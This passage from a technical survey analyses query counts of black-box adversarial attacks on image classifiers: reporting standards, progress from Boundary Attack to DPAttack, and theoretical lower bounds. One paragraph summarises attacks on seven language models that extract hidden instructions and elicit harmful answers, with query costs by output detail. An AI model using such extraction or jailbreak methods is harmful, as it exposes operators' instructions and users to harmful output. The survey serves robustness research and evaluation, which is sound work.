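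Whether an attacker can realistically choose which images to attack depends on their purpose. Suya, Evans and Tian mention insurance fraud with medical images, where any successful image brings in money. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition system has only one face to work with, so the upper percentiles of the query count matter as much as the average.

An attack's average query count can be stable even when its count on a single image is hard to predict. *BlackboxBench* drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class in each set. Average query counts and success rates barely changed across the sets, but results varied widely between images of the same class. This is expected, because the mean of 1,000 independent counts has a standard deviation about 32 times smaller than that of a single count.

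On some images, every attack in *BlackboxBench* failed or needed a very large number of queries. These images are the most likely to be left out of a mean taken only over successful attacks.

### A minimal reporting standard

A query count is much easier to interpret if the evaluator publishes the following with it.

1. The norm, ε, the attacker's goal, the outputs the attacker sees and the exact rule for success. *Back in Black* (2021) notes that the definition of success varies between papers, depending on whether the attack has to respect a query budget, a perturbation budget or both.
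2. The number of images and how the evaluator selected them. If the selection includes images that the model already mislabels, they can inflate the success rate without any attack.
3. The query budget and what counts as one query, with a separate total for flagged queries, the ones that the target system classifies as the unwanted content it is meant to catch. The unit matters even in careful work. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* states a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image but reports a mean of 18,797 with no failures, which is impossible if both figures count the same thing.
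4. The success-at-budget curve over all attacked images, or at least the success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Readers can then look up the budget that fits their own system.
5. The median and other percentiles over all attacked images, with failures entered as "more than the budget". This keeps hard images in the summary without inventing a count for them.
6. All queries divided by the number of successes, both for the full budget and for the best earlier stopping point. The gap between the two figures shows how much an attacker saves by giving up early. The evaluator should choose the stopping point on separate images, since a real attacker doesn't know the results beforehand.
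7. The attack's settings, code version and random seeds. Wu and colleagues found that different settings of the same attack can be best under different conditions, so a comparison may depend on how much tuning each attack received.
8. A file with one line per image, giving the number of queries and whether the attack succeeded, failed or stopped for another reason. With this file, other researchers can calculate any of the statistics above, compare attacks on their shared successes and combine results from tests with different budgets.

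## How far the number of queries has fallen since 2017

Published query counts for decision-based attacks have fallen from about 1.2 million per image in 2017 to a median of 39 in 2026. Much of this fall comes from looser definitions of success. For the same network and required distance, the larger reductions from one attack to the next have been about twofold to elevenfold.

### The counts in order

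In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran old and new attacks on the same ImageNet networks and reported the mean ℓ2 distance after every 2,000 queries. The rows from their paper give the interval in which that mean fell below 10. The results from *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) are for targeted attacks, and all the other rows are for untargeted attacks.

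| Year | Attack | Network | Distance to reach | Queries | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Boundary Attack | ResNet-50 | ℓ2, median 10 | 4,555 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| 2019 | HopSkipJump | ResNet-50 | ℓ2, median 10 | 1,752 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| 2019 | HopSkipJump | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean 10 | over 10,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2020 | QEBA | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean 10 | 2,000–4,000 | Xu and colleagues |
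| 2020 | GeoDA | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean 10 | 8,000–10,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2020 | SurFree | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean 10 | over 10,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2020 | RayS | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, median 8/255 | 328 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| 2024 | ADBA | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | median 273 | *ADBA* |
| 2025 | TtBA | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | median over 1,000 | Liu and colleagues |
| 2025 | Prior-OPT, two surrogates | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean 10 | 2,000–4,000 | Xu and colleagues |
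| 2025 | PARS-OPT, two surrogates | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean 10 | under 2,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2026 | DPAttack | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | median 39 | Liu and colleagues |
| 2026 | GuidedRay (targeted) | DenseNet-121 | ℓ∞, 0.2 | median over 5,000 | Yuan and colleagues |

HopSkipJump appears twice at the same nominal distance, with 1,752 queries in one row and more than 10,000 in the other. Inception-v4 takes larger images, with 268,203 values instead of 150,528, so an ℓ2 distance of 10 allows a smaller change to each value. Hard images also raise a mean more than a median. Only rows that share a network, a norm and a distance show how much the attacks improved.

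### Why the figures for Boundary Attack conflict

Brendel and colleagues reported 1.2 million queries for Boundary Attack on ResNet-50. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that Boundary Attack needed "over 100,000" queries to find small perturbations reliably, but measured 4,555 queries to reach a median distance of 10. These figures are compatible because they refer to different distances.

Brendel and colleagues ran the attack until it stopped improving. Their score for ResNet-50, the median over 250 images of the mean squared change per value, was $10^{-7}$. With values between 0 and 1, this corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of

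$$\sqrt{10^{-7}\times 150{,}528}\approx 0.12.$$

| Median ℓ2 distance on ResNet-50 | Queries by Boundary Attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,555 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| 2.71 | 20,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| about 0.12 | about 1,200,000 | Brendel and colleagues |

Between the first and last rows, each halving of the distance took roughly 2.4 times as many queries. The figure of "over 100,000" has no stated distance, but a distance between 0.12 and 2.71 would fit it.

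A distance of 0.12 is also smaller than most attackers could use. The typical change per value is less than a tenth of one brightness step, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round most of it away. *RoBIC* criticises attack research for ignoring this rounding, since a real attacker has to submit an image file.

The number of queries fell 685-fold, from 1.2 million for Boundary Attack to 1,752 for HopSkipJump, mostly because the allowed distance was relaxed from 0.12 to 10. That change accounts for a factor of 263, and the better attack accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6.

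HopSkipJump's advantage exceeds 2.6-fold at some distances. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, it was between 5-fold and 20-fold at a median distance of 0.56.

### What each new idea saved

The measurements by Xu and colleagues let readers compare the main ideas at equal numbers of queries. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 and Swin, a vision transformer. A smaller distance is better for the attacker.

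| Attack | Year | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 2019 | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| QEBA | 2020 | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| GeoDA | 2020 | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| SurFree | 2020 | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| CGBA-H | 2023 | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
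| ARS-OPT | 2025 | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 2025 | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 2025 | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 2025 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

QEBA estimates directions as HopSkipJump does, but searches in fewer dimensions by drawing its test directions from a smaller set of patterns. On Inception-v4, QEBA reached a distance of 16.54 after 2,000 queries, while HopSkipJump took between 6,000 and 8,000 queries to reach the same distance.

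Xu and colleagues tested this idea more cleanly by running the same attack, ARS-OPT, with and without it. The restricted version, ARS-OPT-S, draws its directions from a space of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203. On Inception-v4, it needed between 4,000 and 6,000 queries to reach a mean distance of 10, while the full version needed between 8,000 and 10,000.

Searching a smaller space saves queries only if enough of the gradient lies inside it. For a fixed number of yes-or-no tests, the squared cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Reducing the number of dimensions by a factor of 28.5 therefore multiplies the squared similarity by about 28.5, but only for the part of the gradient inside the smaller space. The attacker gains if that part contains more than 1/28.5, or 3.5%, of the gradient's squared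 length. A randomly chosen space of the same size would contain 3.5% on average, so it would save nothing.

GeoDA treats the decision boundary as nearly flat around the picture. On Inception-v4, this cut the distance after 2,000 queries to less than half of HopSkipJump's. Most of that advantage was gone by 10,000 queries, and on Swin, GeoDA ended well behind HopSkipJump. The flat approximation probably helps most while the distance is still large and small errors in direction matter less.

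The results for SurFree, which also relies on geometry, conflict. *RoBIC* lists it among the attacks that need fewer than a thousand queries, but Xu and colleagues found that it performed worse than HopSkipJump after 10,000. Three of the four people behind *RoBIC* also created SurFree, so they may have known better how to run it. They found that 5,000 queries halved ResNet-50's accuracy at a distance equivalent to about 4.2 in ℓ2. Outside support came later from Liu and colleagues, who got a 52% success rate on the same model with the same number of queries and a distance limit of 5.

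In *TtBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) mix the current direction with the one perpendicular to the boundary. They use binary search to find the mix at which the boundary is as far away as it is along the current direction. The attack then uses two thirds as much of the perpendicular direction, which they found to be close to the best choice. They report better results than earlier attacks on most of the datasets and models they tried, but TtBA did poorly in the ℓ∞ tests by Liu and colleagues.

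RayS uses about ten queries to measure the distance to the boundary along a promising direction. ADBA compares two directions by testing both at the same distance, without measuring the exact distance to the boundary along either. If only one changes the label, that direction is better. If both change it, ADBA tries a shorter distance. If neither does at the current best distance, ADBA drops both.

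Suppose each of the two directions independently has probability $a$ of changing the label at the test distance. The test separates them if exactly one changes the label, which happens with probability $2a(1-a)$. This probability reaches its maximum of one half when $a$ is one half, so a comparison at that distance takes two attempts on average, or four queries. The version of ADBA that aims for this distance used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison in practice.

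On six ImageNet networks, this version reduced the median query count by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 compared with RayS. Both attacks succeeded at least 98.8% of the time at ε = 0.05, so failures can't explain the difference.

**Borrowing gradients from a surrogate model.** Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, add a surrogate's gradient to the random directions that Sign-OPT tests. Their attack, Prior-OPT, measures how much the surrogate's suggestion shortens the distance to the target's boundary, and weights the suggestion accordingly. If the surrogate's gradient has cosine similarity $\alpha$ with the true one, the expected squared similarity of the combined estimate is

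$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{(2/\pi)(q-2)+1}{d-1},$$

where $q$ is the number of directions, including the surrogate's, and $d$ is the number of values in the picture.

For the cat photograph with $q$ = 200, random directions alone give a typical similarity of about 0.03. Adding a surrogate with a similarity of only 0.1 raises this to about 0.10, which would take around 2,600 random directions without the surrogate.

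The reduction in queries depends on which surrogate the attacker has. Against Swin, adding ResNet-50, a convolutional network, only reduced the mean distance after 10,000 queries from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding ConViT, a transformer like Swin, reduced it to 4.90, and adding three more surrogates reduced it to 2.58.

The savings from different ideas don't multiply. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients to ARS-OPT. When Xu and colleagues also restricted PARS-OPT to a smaller search space, its mean distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries rose from 9.91 to 20.52.

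### Harder tasks and newer targets

The latest attacks sometimes need more queries because they attempt harder tasks. RayS needs a few hundred queries for an untargeted attack on an ordinary ImageNet network. Yuan and colleagues tested it on targeted attacks against DenseNet-121 with ε = 0.2, four times the usual ℓ∞ budget, and it did not succeed on any of the 1,000 images within 5,000 queries.

A large part of the difficulty is finding any direction that leads to the target class. Directions based on a picture of the target class reached it in 10.1% of trials, compared with 0.5% for directions based on a picture from an unrelated class. GuidedRay therefore makes rotated, cropped, recoloured and noisy versions of a target-class picture and uses one query to test the direction based on each version.

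GuidedRay fooled the network on 30% of images after 1,647 queries, while HopSkipJump needed 4,043 to reach the same rate. This is a 2.5-fold improvement at a fixed threshold, though comparing either targeted attack with an untargeted one that needed 39 queries would wrongly suggest that attacks had become less efficient. Supplying 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%, so the description of the task should also include the number of pictures the attacker has.

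*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports needing nearly 70% fewer queries when the attack uses edges in the target-class image. This figure is also for targeted attacks, so it can't extend the timeline for untargeted ones.

Networks with the same name can also differ between papers. *ADBA* found that RayS needed a median of 721 queries on ResNet-50, while Chen and Gu had reported 296 in 2020 with the same ε and query budget. The likely reason is that the later tests used the latest published weights, which came from a different training run. *RoBIC* also found that two ordinarily trained versions of ResNet-50 differed by a factor of about 1.6 in the distance needed to halve their accuracy.

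ADBA needed 2.6 times fewer queries than RayS on the network where both ran. Their published figures are almost the same, but they come from different weights. ADBA's median was 273 on the newer weights, and RayS needed 296 on the older ones. Comparing only these two figures would wrongly suggest that attacks had hardly improved between 2020 and 2024.

Query counts can rise again when the target is a more recent kind of model, such as CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean distance was 35.71 on CLIP, compared with 9.90 on Swin. Within the distance limit that Xu and colleagues set, Sign-OPT succeeded on only 19.4% of images against CLIP, while PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 78.8%.

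### Comparison with SHA-1

Cryptographers have a clearer record of how the computation needed for an attack has fallen. SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. A generic search should need about $2^{80}$ hash computations to find a *collision*, a pair of different files with the same fingerprint.

*Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) described an attack that needed fewer than $2^{69}$ SHA-1 computations. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reported a collision found with about $2^{63.1}$, and *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) reduced the number to about $2^{61.2}$. The figure fell by a factor of more than 200 between 2005 and 2020. Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu, from the 2005 team, are among the creators of GuidedRay.

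In both fields, the least work known to be enough for a fixed attack task can only fall, so defenders need a safety margin. NIST stopped allowing US federal agencies to create digital signatures with SHA-1 after 2013, more than three years before anyone produced a collision. A similar margin on a classifier's query count would have to be large. If an evaluator had measured 3,591 queries with HopSkipJump in 2019 and allowed for later attacks needing only a tenth as many, RayS would have used up the whole margin a year later.

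The SHA-1 figures are much easier to compare than query counts for classifiers because every cryptanalyst attacked the same published function. They also agreed that a break meant finding two different files with the same fingerprint. SHA-1 had a stated security level of 80 bits, so an attack needing $2^{69}$ SHA-1 computations showed that it was weaker than expected. A classifier usually has no stated minimum number of queries, its weights change while its name stays the same, and each evaluator chooses the distance that counts as success.

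### Whether the gains are shrinking

For untargeted ℓ2 attacks without a surrogate, progress on Inception-v4 seems to have stalled. QEBA (2020) still had the smallest mean distance after 10,000 queries, at 3.66, compared with 4.10 for CGBA-H (2023) and 3.92 for ARS-OPT-S (2025).

On Swin, however, ARS-OPT-S was closer to the original after 6,000 queries (6.88) than QEBA was after 10,000 (7.02), so it needed at least 40% fewer queries to reach QEBA's final distance. Tests on Inception-v4 alone would not have shown this improvement. Xu and colleagues ran all of these attacks themselves, and the developers of QEBA and CGBA-H might have got different results.

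A faster proven convergence rate has not always meant fewer queries. ARS-OPT uses momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version approaches the best direction at a rate of $1/T^2$ after $T$ rounds, compared with a guarantee of $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries, at 9.30 compared with 8.79, though it was clearly ahead on Swin. The proof assumes that the distance to the boundary is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which need not be true of real networks.

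Under an ℓ∞ budget, newer attacks are still reducing query counts by as large a proportion as before. On the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues tested, the median number of queries fell by a factor of 2.6 from RayS to ADBA and again from ADBA to DPAttack. The number of queries saved fell from 161 to 63, and another reduction by the same factor would save only 24.

Attacks on adversarially trained networks have improved much less. In targeted attacks on one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues raised the best success rate within 5,000 queries from 1.3% to 5.7%.

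## The fewest queries any attack could need

A proof that every possible attack needs at least a certain number of queries would show how much further a model's query count could fall, which testing with more attacks never does. If the best known attack needed 1,200 queries and someone proved that every attack needs at least 1,000, later attacks could save at most 200. The count would then describe the model rather than the attack software. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) notes that such lower bounds can also inform how many queries a service should allow each user.

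### What the attacker knows beforehand

A lower bound requires that the attacker lack some knowledge. In Głuch and Urbanke's definition, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the task, including every correct label, but not the training sample.

The attack has two stages. First the attacker makes at most $q$ queries, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. Then the attacker commits to a perturbation rule $p$, which moves every possible input by at most ε. Write $f_S$ for the classifier trained on a random sample $S$, $AR(f_S,p)$ for the share of inputs it mislabels after the rule has moved them, and $AR(f_S,\epsilon)$ for the largest share that any rule could achieve. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ for which some attacker satisfies

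$$\Pr_S\Big[AR(f_S,p)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,AR(f_S,\epsilon)\Big]\ \ge\ 0.99.$$

If an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause errors on 80% of inputs, a black-box attacker has to cause them on at least 40%.

This $q$ is a total for the whole distribution of inputs. Square Attack and HopSkipJump make new queries for every image, whereas this attacker finishes querying before it receives the images it will attack. A query complexity of 1,000 therefore means 1,000 queries in total, not 1,000 per image. Głuch and Urbanke modelled their definition on an early black-box attack that used its queries to train a surrogate model and then worked only on the surrogate. They accept that it is equally valid to ask how many queries an attack needs for one given input.

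### Counting the possible answers

Their main theorem depends on how widely a single perturbation rule can work. Let $s$ be the largest share of training outcomes for which any one rule succeeds, and κ the failure probability the attacker may have, which is 0.01 in the definition above. Then

$$q \ \ge\ \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

If each rule works against only a small share of the classifiers that training could produce, the attacker needs many queries to find out which rule to use.

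The proof treats the attack as a tree that branches on the answer to each query. The theorem covers classifiers with two labels, so each query has two possible answers and $q$ queries have at most $2^q$ possible sequences of answers. The attacker can therefore produce at most $2^q$ different rules. Each rule works for at most a share $s$ of the classifiers, so together they cover at most a share $2^q s$, which must be at least $1-\kappa$. Głuch and Urbanke express the last step in terms of entropy, but simple counting gives the same bound.

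Suppose no rule works against more than one in $2^{20}$ of the possible classifiers, or about one in a million. With 19 queries, the attacker can choose among 524,288 rules, which cover at most half of the classifiers. With 20, the attacker can choose among 1,048,576 rules, which could cover them all. The attacker therefore needs at least 20 queries, though 20 may not be enough.

The same counting gives a much weaker bound when answers are more detailed. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels, so two queries have a million possible sequences of answers. A million rules would cover at most 95% of the classifiers, short of the required 99%, so the bound drops from 20 queries to 3. A list of 1,000 confidence scores can take far more than $2^{20}$ values, so the bound for a score-based attacker is only one query.

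A label can also carry much less than one bit, because the attacker learns little from an answer that was easy to predict. If each query has a 1% chance of changing the label from "tabby cat", its answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, and collecting 20 bits takes at least about 250 queries. A query with a 50% chance of changing the label carries a full bit. Decision-based attacks therefore get more information per query by testing close to the decision boundary, as ADBA does when it chooses its test distance.

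### Two artificial tasks

Głuch and Urbanke's first example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel line segments of length $m$, a distance $z$ apart, and each input's label is the segment it lies on. The training sample contains $2m$ examples, about one per unit of length on each segment. Where the sample leaves a wide gap on one segment, the closest example to an input in the gap may lie on the other segment, and the classifier then mislabels the input. An attacker who can move inputs by $z/10$ can exploit only gaps wider than about $1.8z$, and doesn't know where those gaps are.

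Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries has to grow in proportion to $m$. The proof covers attackers who achieve nearly all of the possible error, up to an unspecified fraction that depends on $z$, so it leaves open how many queries it would take to achieve half of the error. The segments also get longer as $m$ grows, so a larger sample gives the attacker more gaps to find without better protecting each input. An attacker targeting one input only has to explore its surroundings, which look much the same however long the segments are, so the number of queries per input would probably not grow with $m$.

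A classifier that separates the same two segments with a straight line is much easier to attack, because two binary searches find two points on the line and the number of queries doesn't depend on $m$. A support vector machine, which places the line midway between the classes, leaves no errors within $z/10$ once $m$ is large enough. Its query complexity is zero, because an attack has to achieve only half of the possible adversarial error, which is also zero. A classifier so predictable that an attacker can fool it without any queries has a query complexity of zero too, so query complexity means little without the adversarial error.

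The second example uses two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. This network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke cite an earlier experiment with $d$ = 500 and a million training examples, in which the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, yet moving inputs by about 0.18 could make the network misclassify half of them.

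For this task the lower bound is proportional to $d$, but the proof replaces the network's errors with a single round cap at a random position on the spheres. When $d$ is large, a rule that pushes inputs towards one position fails if the cap is almost anywhere else. Głuch and Urbanke only conjecture that the real network's errors are at least as hard to find as the cap. They expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough, or 250,000 for $d$ = 500, because describing an ellipsoid takes about that many numbers.

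They also prove a bound that grows with accuracy. Let δ be the error rate, η the adversarial error, and $C\delta$ the highest probability, over training samples, that the classifier mislabels any particular input within the attacker's reach. Then

$$q\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}.$$

With $C$ = 1, the figures from the sphere experiment imply that an attack needs at least 64 queries. For a classifier with a 5% error rate and an adversarial error of 100%, the bound is 3. Even 3 is too high, because inputs that an attacker has pushed towards the boundary are misclassified more often than ordinary ones, which makes $C$ larger and the bound smaller.

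### Attackers who must find every adversarial example

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner set a stricter task in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attacker receives $n$ inputs, can query a classifier from a known family, and must return an adversarial example for every input that has one. The query complexity is a bound on the number of queries, as a function of $n$, that must hold for every classifier in the family and every choice of inputs. Dividing this bound by $n$ gives something close to the per-image counts in experiments, but one hard classifier or one missed example can make the bound infinite.

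This happens even with linear classifiers in the plane. If the attacker may move an input by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1, the allowed region is a diamond, and any line that cuts it also cuts off a corner. Five queries, one for the input and one for each corner, are therefore enough to determine whether an adversarial example exists. Under the ℓ2 norm the region is a disc, and for any fixed number of queries, a line can cut off a sliver thin enough that they all miss it.

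A slightly looser rule for success makes the number of queries finite again. Suppose the attacker must find every adversarial example within a distance of 1 but may also count those between 1 and 1.01. A regular polygon with 23 corners fits between the two circles, so 24 queries are enough, including the one for the original input. The looser rule doesn't help for other families, such as classifiers that each label a single point in the plane 1 and everything else 0, because no finite number of queries is sure to find that point.

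Ashtiani and colleagues also connect attacks that need few queries with robust training. If a perfect attack needs only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the perturbation budget, a trainer can add the queried points to the training set and learn to label them correctly. For many families of classifiers, robust learning then takes only moderately more examples than ordinary learning. Where robust learning takes far more examples, no such attack exists, though an attack that misses 1% of the vulnerable inputs might still need few queries.

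An older lower bound comes from work on spam filters and similar detectors. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, consider filters whose blocked inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The attacker wants to get past the filter with nearly the smallest possible change. In the worst case, every attack needs at least

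$$\max\{D,\,L\}$$

queries, where $D$ is the number of values in the input and $L$ the number of steps in a binary search for the size of the change. If the attacker's first upper and lower estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 and the result has to be within 1% of the smallest change, $L$ is 10. For an input the size of the cat photograph, $D$ is 150,528.

RayS reached its ℓ∞ target on ResNet-50 with 328 queries, which doesn't contradict this lower bound. RayS only had to find an adversarial example within a fixed distance of the original image, not one close to the smallest change that would work. An ordinary network like ResNet-50 also need not be the worst case, and it isn't known to have a convex class.

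Nelson and colleagues also show that attackers can evade these filters without reconstructing the decision boundary. Their method for changes measured in ℓ1 distance takes on the order of $L+\sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, while reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many. For changes measured in ℓ2 distance, even finding a near-smallest change can take exponentially many queries. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs approximate knowledge of the boundary, which is plausible for a rule that covers all inputs but not for an attack on a single input.

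### Numbers that are enough

Theorists have also published very large query figures that are sufficient rather than necessary, and these place no limit on better attacks. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu and colleagues ask how many random directions, each a list of $d$ plus and minus signs, an attacker has to draw before one roughly matches the gradient. They prove that

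$$m \ \ge\ -\ln(\delta)\,e^{C d\zeta^2}$$

draws are enough to include one with a cosine similarity of at least ζ, with probability $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is a constant no smaller than 1.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a similarity of 0.1 with probability one half and $C$ = 1, the formula gives $0.69\times e^{30.7}$, or about $1.5\times10^{13}$ directions. For the cat photograph, it gives a number with more than 650 digits.

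Even random guessing should do much better than this. If the gradient is spread over many values, its similarity with a random sign pattern roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. On CIFAR-10, a similarity of 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations from zero, and about 46 million random guesses give a 50% chance of reaching it.

Real attacks need far fewer queries because they don't guess blindly. HopSkipJump, for example, uses the answers from all the directions it draws, not just from one that fits. By the approximation of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 49 label queries around a boundary point give an expected similarity of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image.

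Attackers can also search a smaller space, as Bandits does with its tiles. With one sign per 4-by-4 tile in each color channel, a CIFAR-10 image has 192 unknowns, and fewer than ten random draws give an even chance that at least one reaches a similarity of 0.1 with the tile-averaged gradient.

The attacker also doesn't need to match the gradient closely. Liu and colleagues note that getting the signs right for the largest 20–30% of the gradient's components is enough to fool networks on more than 70% of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, fewer than a quarter of their own attack's runs succeeded. The successful runs took a median of 143 queries with a fixed block size and 83 with a chosen one.

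They also prove a lower bound, but only for the halving search that RayS uses. To recover the sign of an isolated value in an ImageNet picture, this search needs on the order of $\log_2 150{,}528 \approx 17$ queries. Their own attack groups the values differently and, under their assumptions, can avoid many of these queries. The bound therefore doesn't rule out attacks that search differently and need fewer queries.

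### Trained deep networks

None of these lower bounds covers an ordinary trained deep network. One result by Głuch and Urbanke applies to any two-class classifier with separated classes, but only after the operator adds a defence that randomises how the classifier divides the input space. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is the distance between the classes divided by $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$. For a picture with 150,528 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, so guaranteeing at least ten queries requires ε below about 1/3,880 of the distance between the classes.

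Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, study a setting closer to deployed systems. They attacked seven language models to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers and recover text that the models had been made to forget. They prove that if each reply reveals at most $I$ bits about what the attacker wants to know, the attacker needs at least $\log_2(1/\kappa)/I$ queries to bring the failure probability down to $\kappa$.

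The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the attacker wants to know the result of a fair coin toss and one reply reveals it. That reply carries one bit and one query is enough, but with κ = 0.001 the formula demands ten. For a yes-or-no question, the standard inequality behind their proof gives only about $1/I$ queries when κ is small. Their bound for a hidden string with $K$ equally likely values is more useful:

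$$N\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\kappa)\log_2 K-1}{I}.$$

With $K=2^{20}$, one bit per reply and κ = 0.01, this gives 19 queries, close to the 20 in the example of perturbation rules.

In the experiments, attacks needed about a thousand queries when the model returned only the answer, about a hundred when it also returned token scores, and a few dozen when it returned its written reasoning. For the two attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the count fell roughly in proportion to $1/I$. This is good evidence that those attacks need fewer queries when outputs are more detailed. It doesn't establish a minimum for other attacks, partly because Kaneko and Baldwin estimated $I$ with methods designed to give lower bounds, and underestimating $I$ makes the supposed minimum too high.

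For small networks, most theoretical results favor attackers. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* gives an efficient method for learning such a network from its answers. The attacker can then look for adversarial examples without querying the network again. The paper suggests that adding suitable noise to the answers might make a proof of hardness possible.

Applying Głuch and Urbanke's theorem to a deep network would require proving that no perturbation rule works against more than a small share of the networks that training could produce. Experiments can't prove this, because however many networks and rules a researcher tries, an untested rule might work against a larger share, just as an untested attack might need fewer queries.

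Evidence from ordinary image classifiers suggests that some rules work widely. Square Attack's random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. If other training runs of VGG-16 share this weakness, an attacker who knows the architecture can cause half of the possible errors without any queries, and the network's query complexity at that budget is zero.

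## Whether query counts agree with white-box and certified robustness

White-box and black-box attacks generally rank two networks the same way when one is much more robust than the other, but not when the two are close. *RoBIC* reports a negative correlation between white-box and black-box robustness. This seems to contradict *RobustBlack*, in which Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that networks resisting strong white-box attacks usually resist black-box attacks too.

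### Half-distortion on sixteen models

The team behind *RoBIC* ran one white-box attack and one decision-based attack, SurFree, on 16 ImageNet models. SurFree could make 5,000 queries per image. The benchmark measures the size of a change as its root mean square on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, so a distortion of 1 means that a typical value moves by one step. As the allowed distortion $D$ grows, the share of images that the model still labels correctly falls roughly exponentially:

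$$\eta(D)=\eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D},\qquad D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The *half-distortion*, $D_{1/2}$, is the distortion that halves a model's original accuracy. One version of ResNet-50 labels 77.9% of images correctly and has a black-box half-distortion of 2.77. Its accuracy should therefore be about 39% at a distortion of 2.77 and 19% at 5.54. The measure allows a fair comparison between accurate and inaccurate models because each is measured against its own original accuracy.

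| Model | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion |
|---|---|---|
| DualPathNetwork 68b | 0.08 | 3.82 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| SEResNeXt50 | 0.12 | 5.01 |
| EfficientNet | 0.17 | 3.56 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 0.19 | 2.37 |
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 0.31 | 4.35 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2.56 | 9.88 |

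Some pairs of models rank in the opposite order under white-box and black-box attacks. AlexNet has one of the highest half-distortions under the white-box attack but the lowest under the black-box attack. NoisyStudent, an EfficientNet trained differently, is slightly more robust than the plain EfficientNet against the white-box attack but much less robust against SurFree.

Across all the models, however, the negative correlation is very weak. The table below gives Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the published half-distortions. It is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

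| Models included | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 16 | +0.14 |
| Without the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | −0.04 |
| Also without VGG16 and AdvProp | −0.27 |
| Without the adversarially trained ResNet-50, AlexNet and NoisyStudent | +0.37 |

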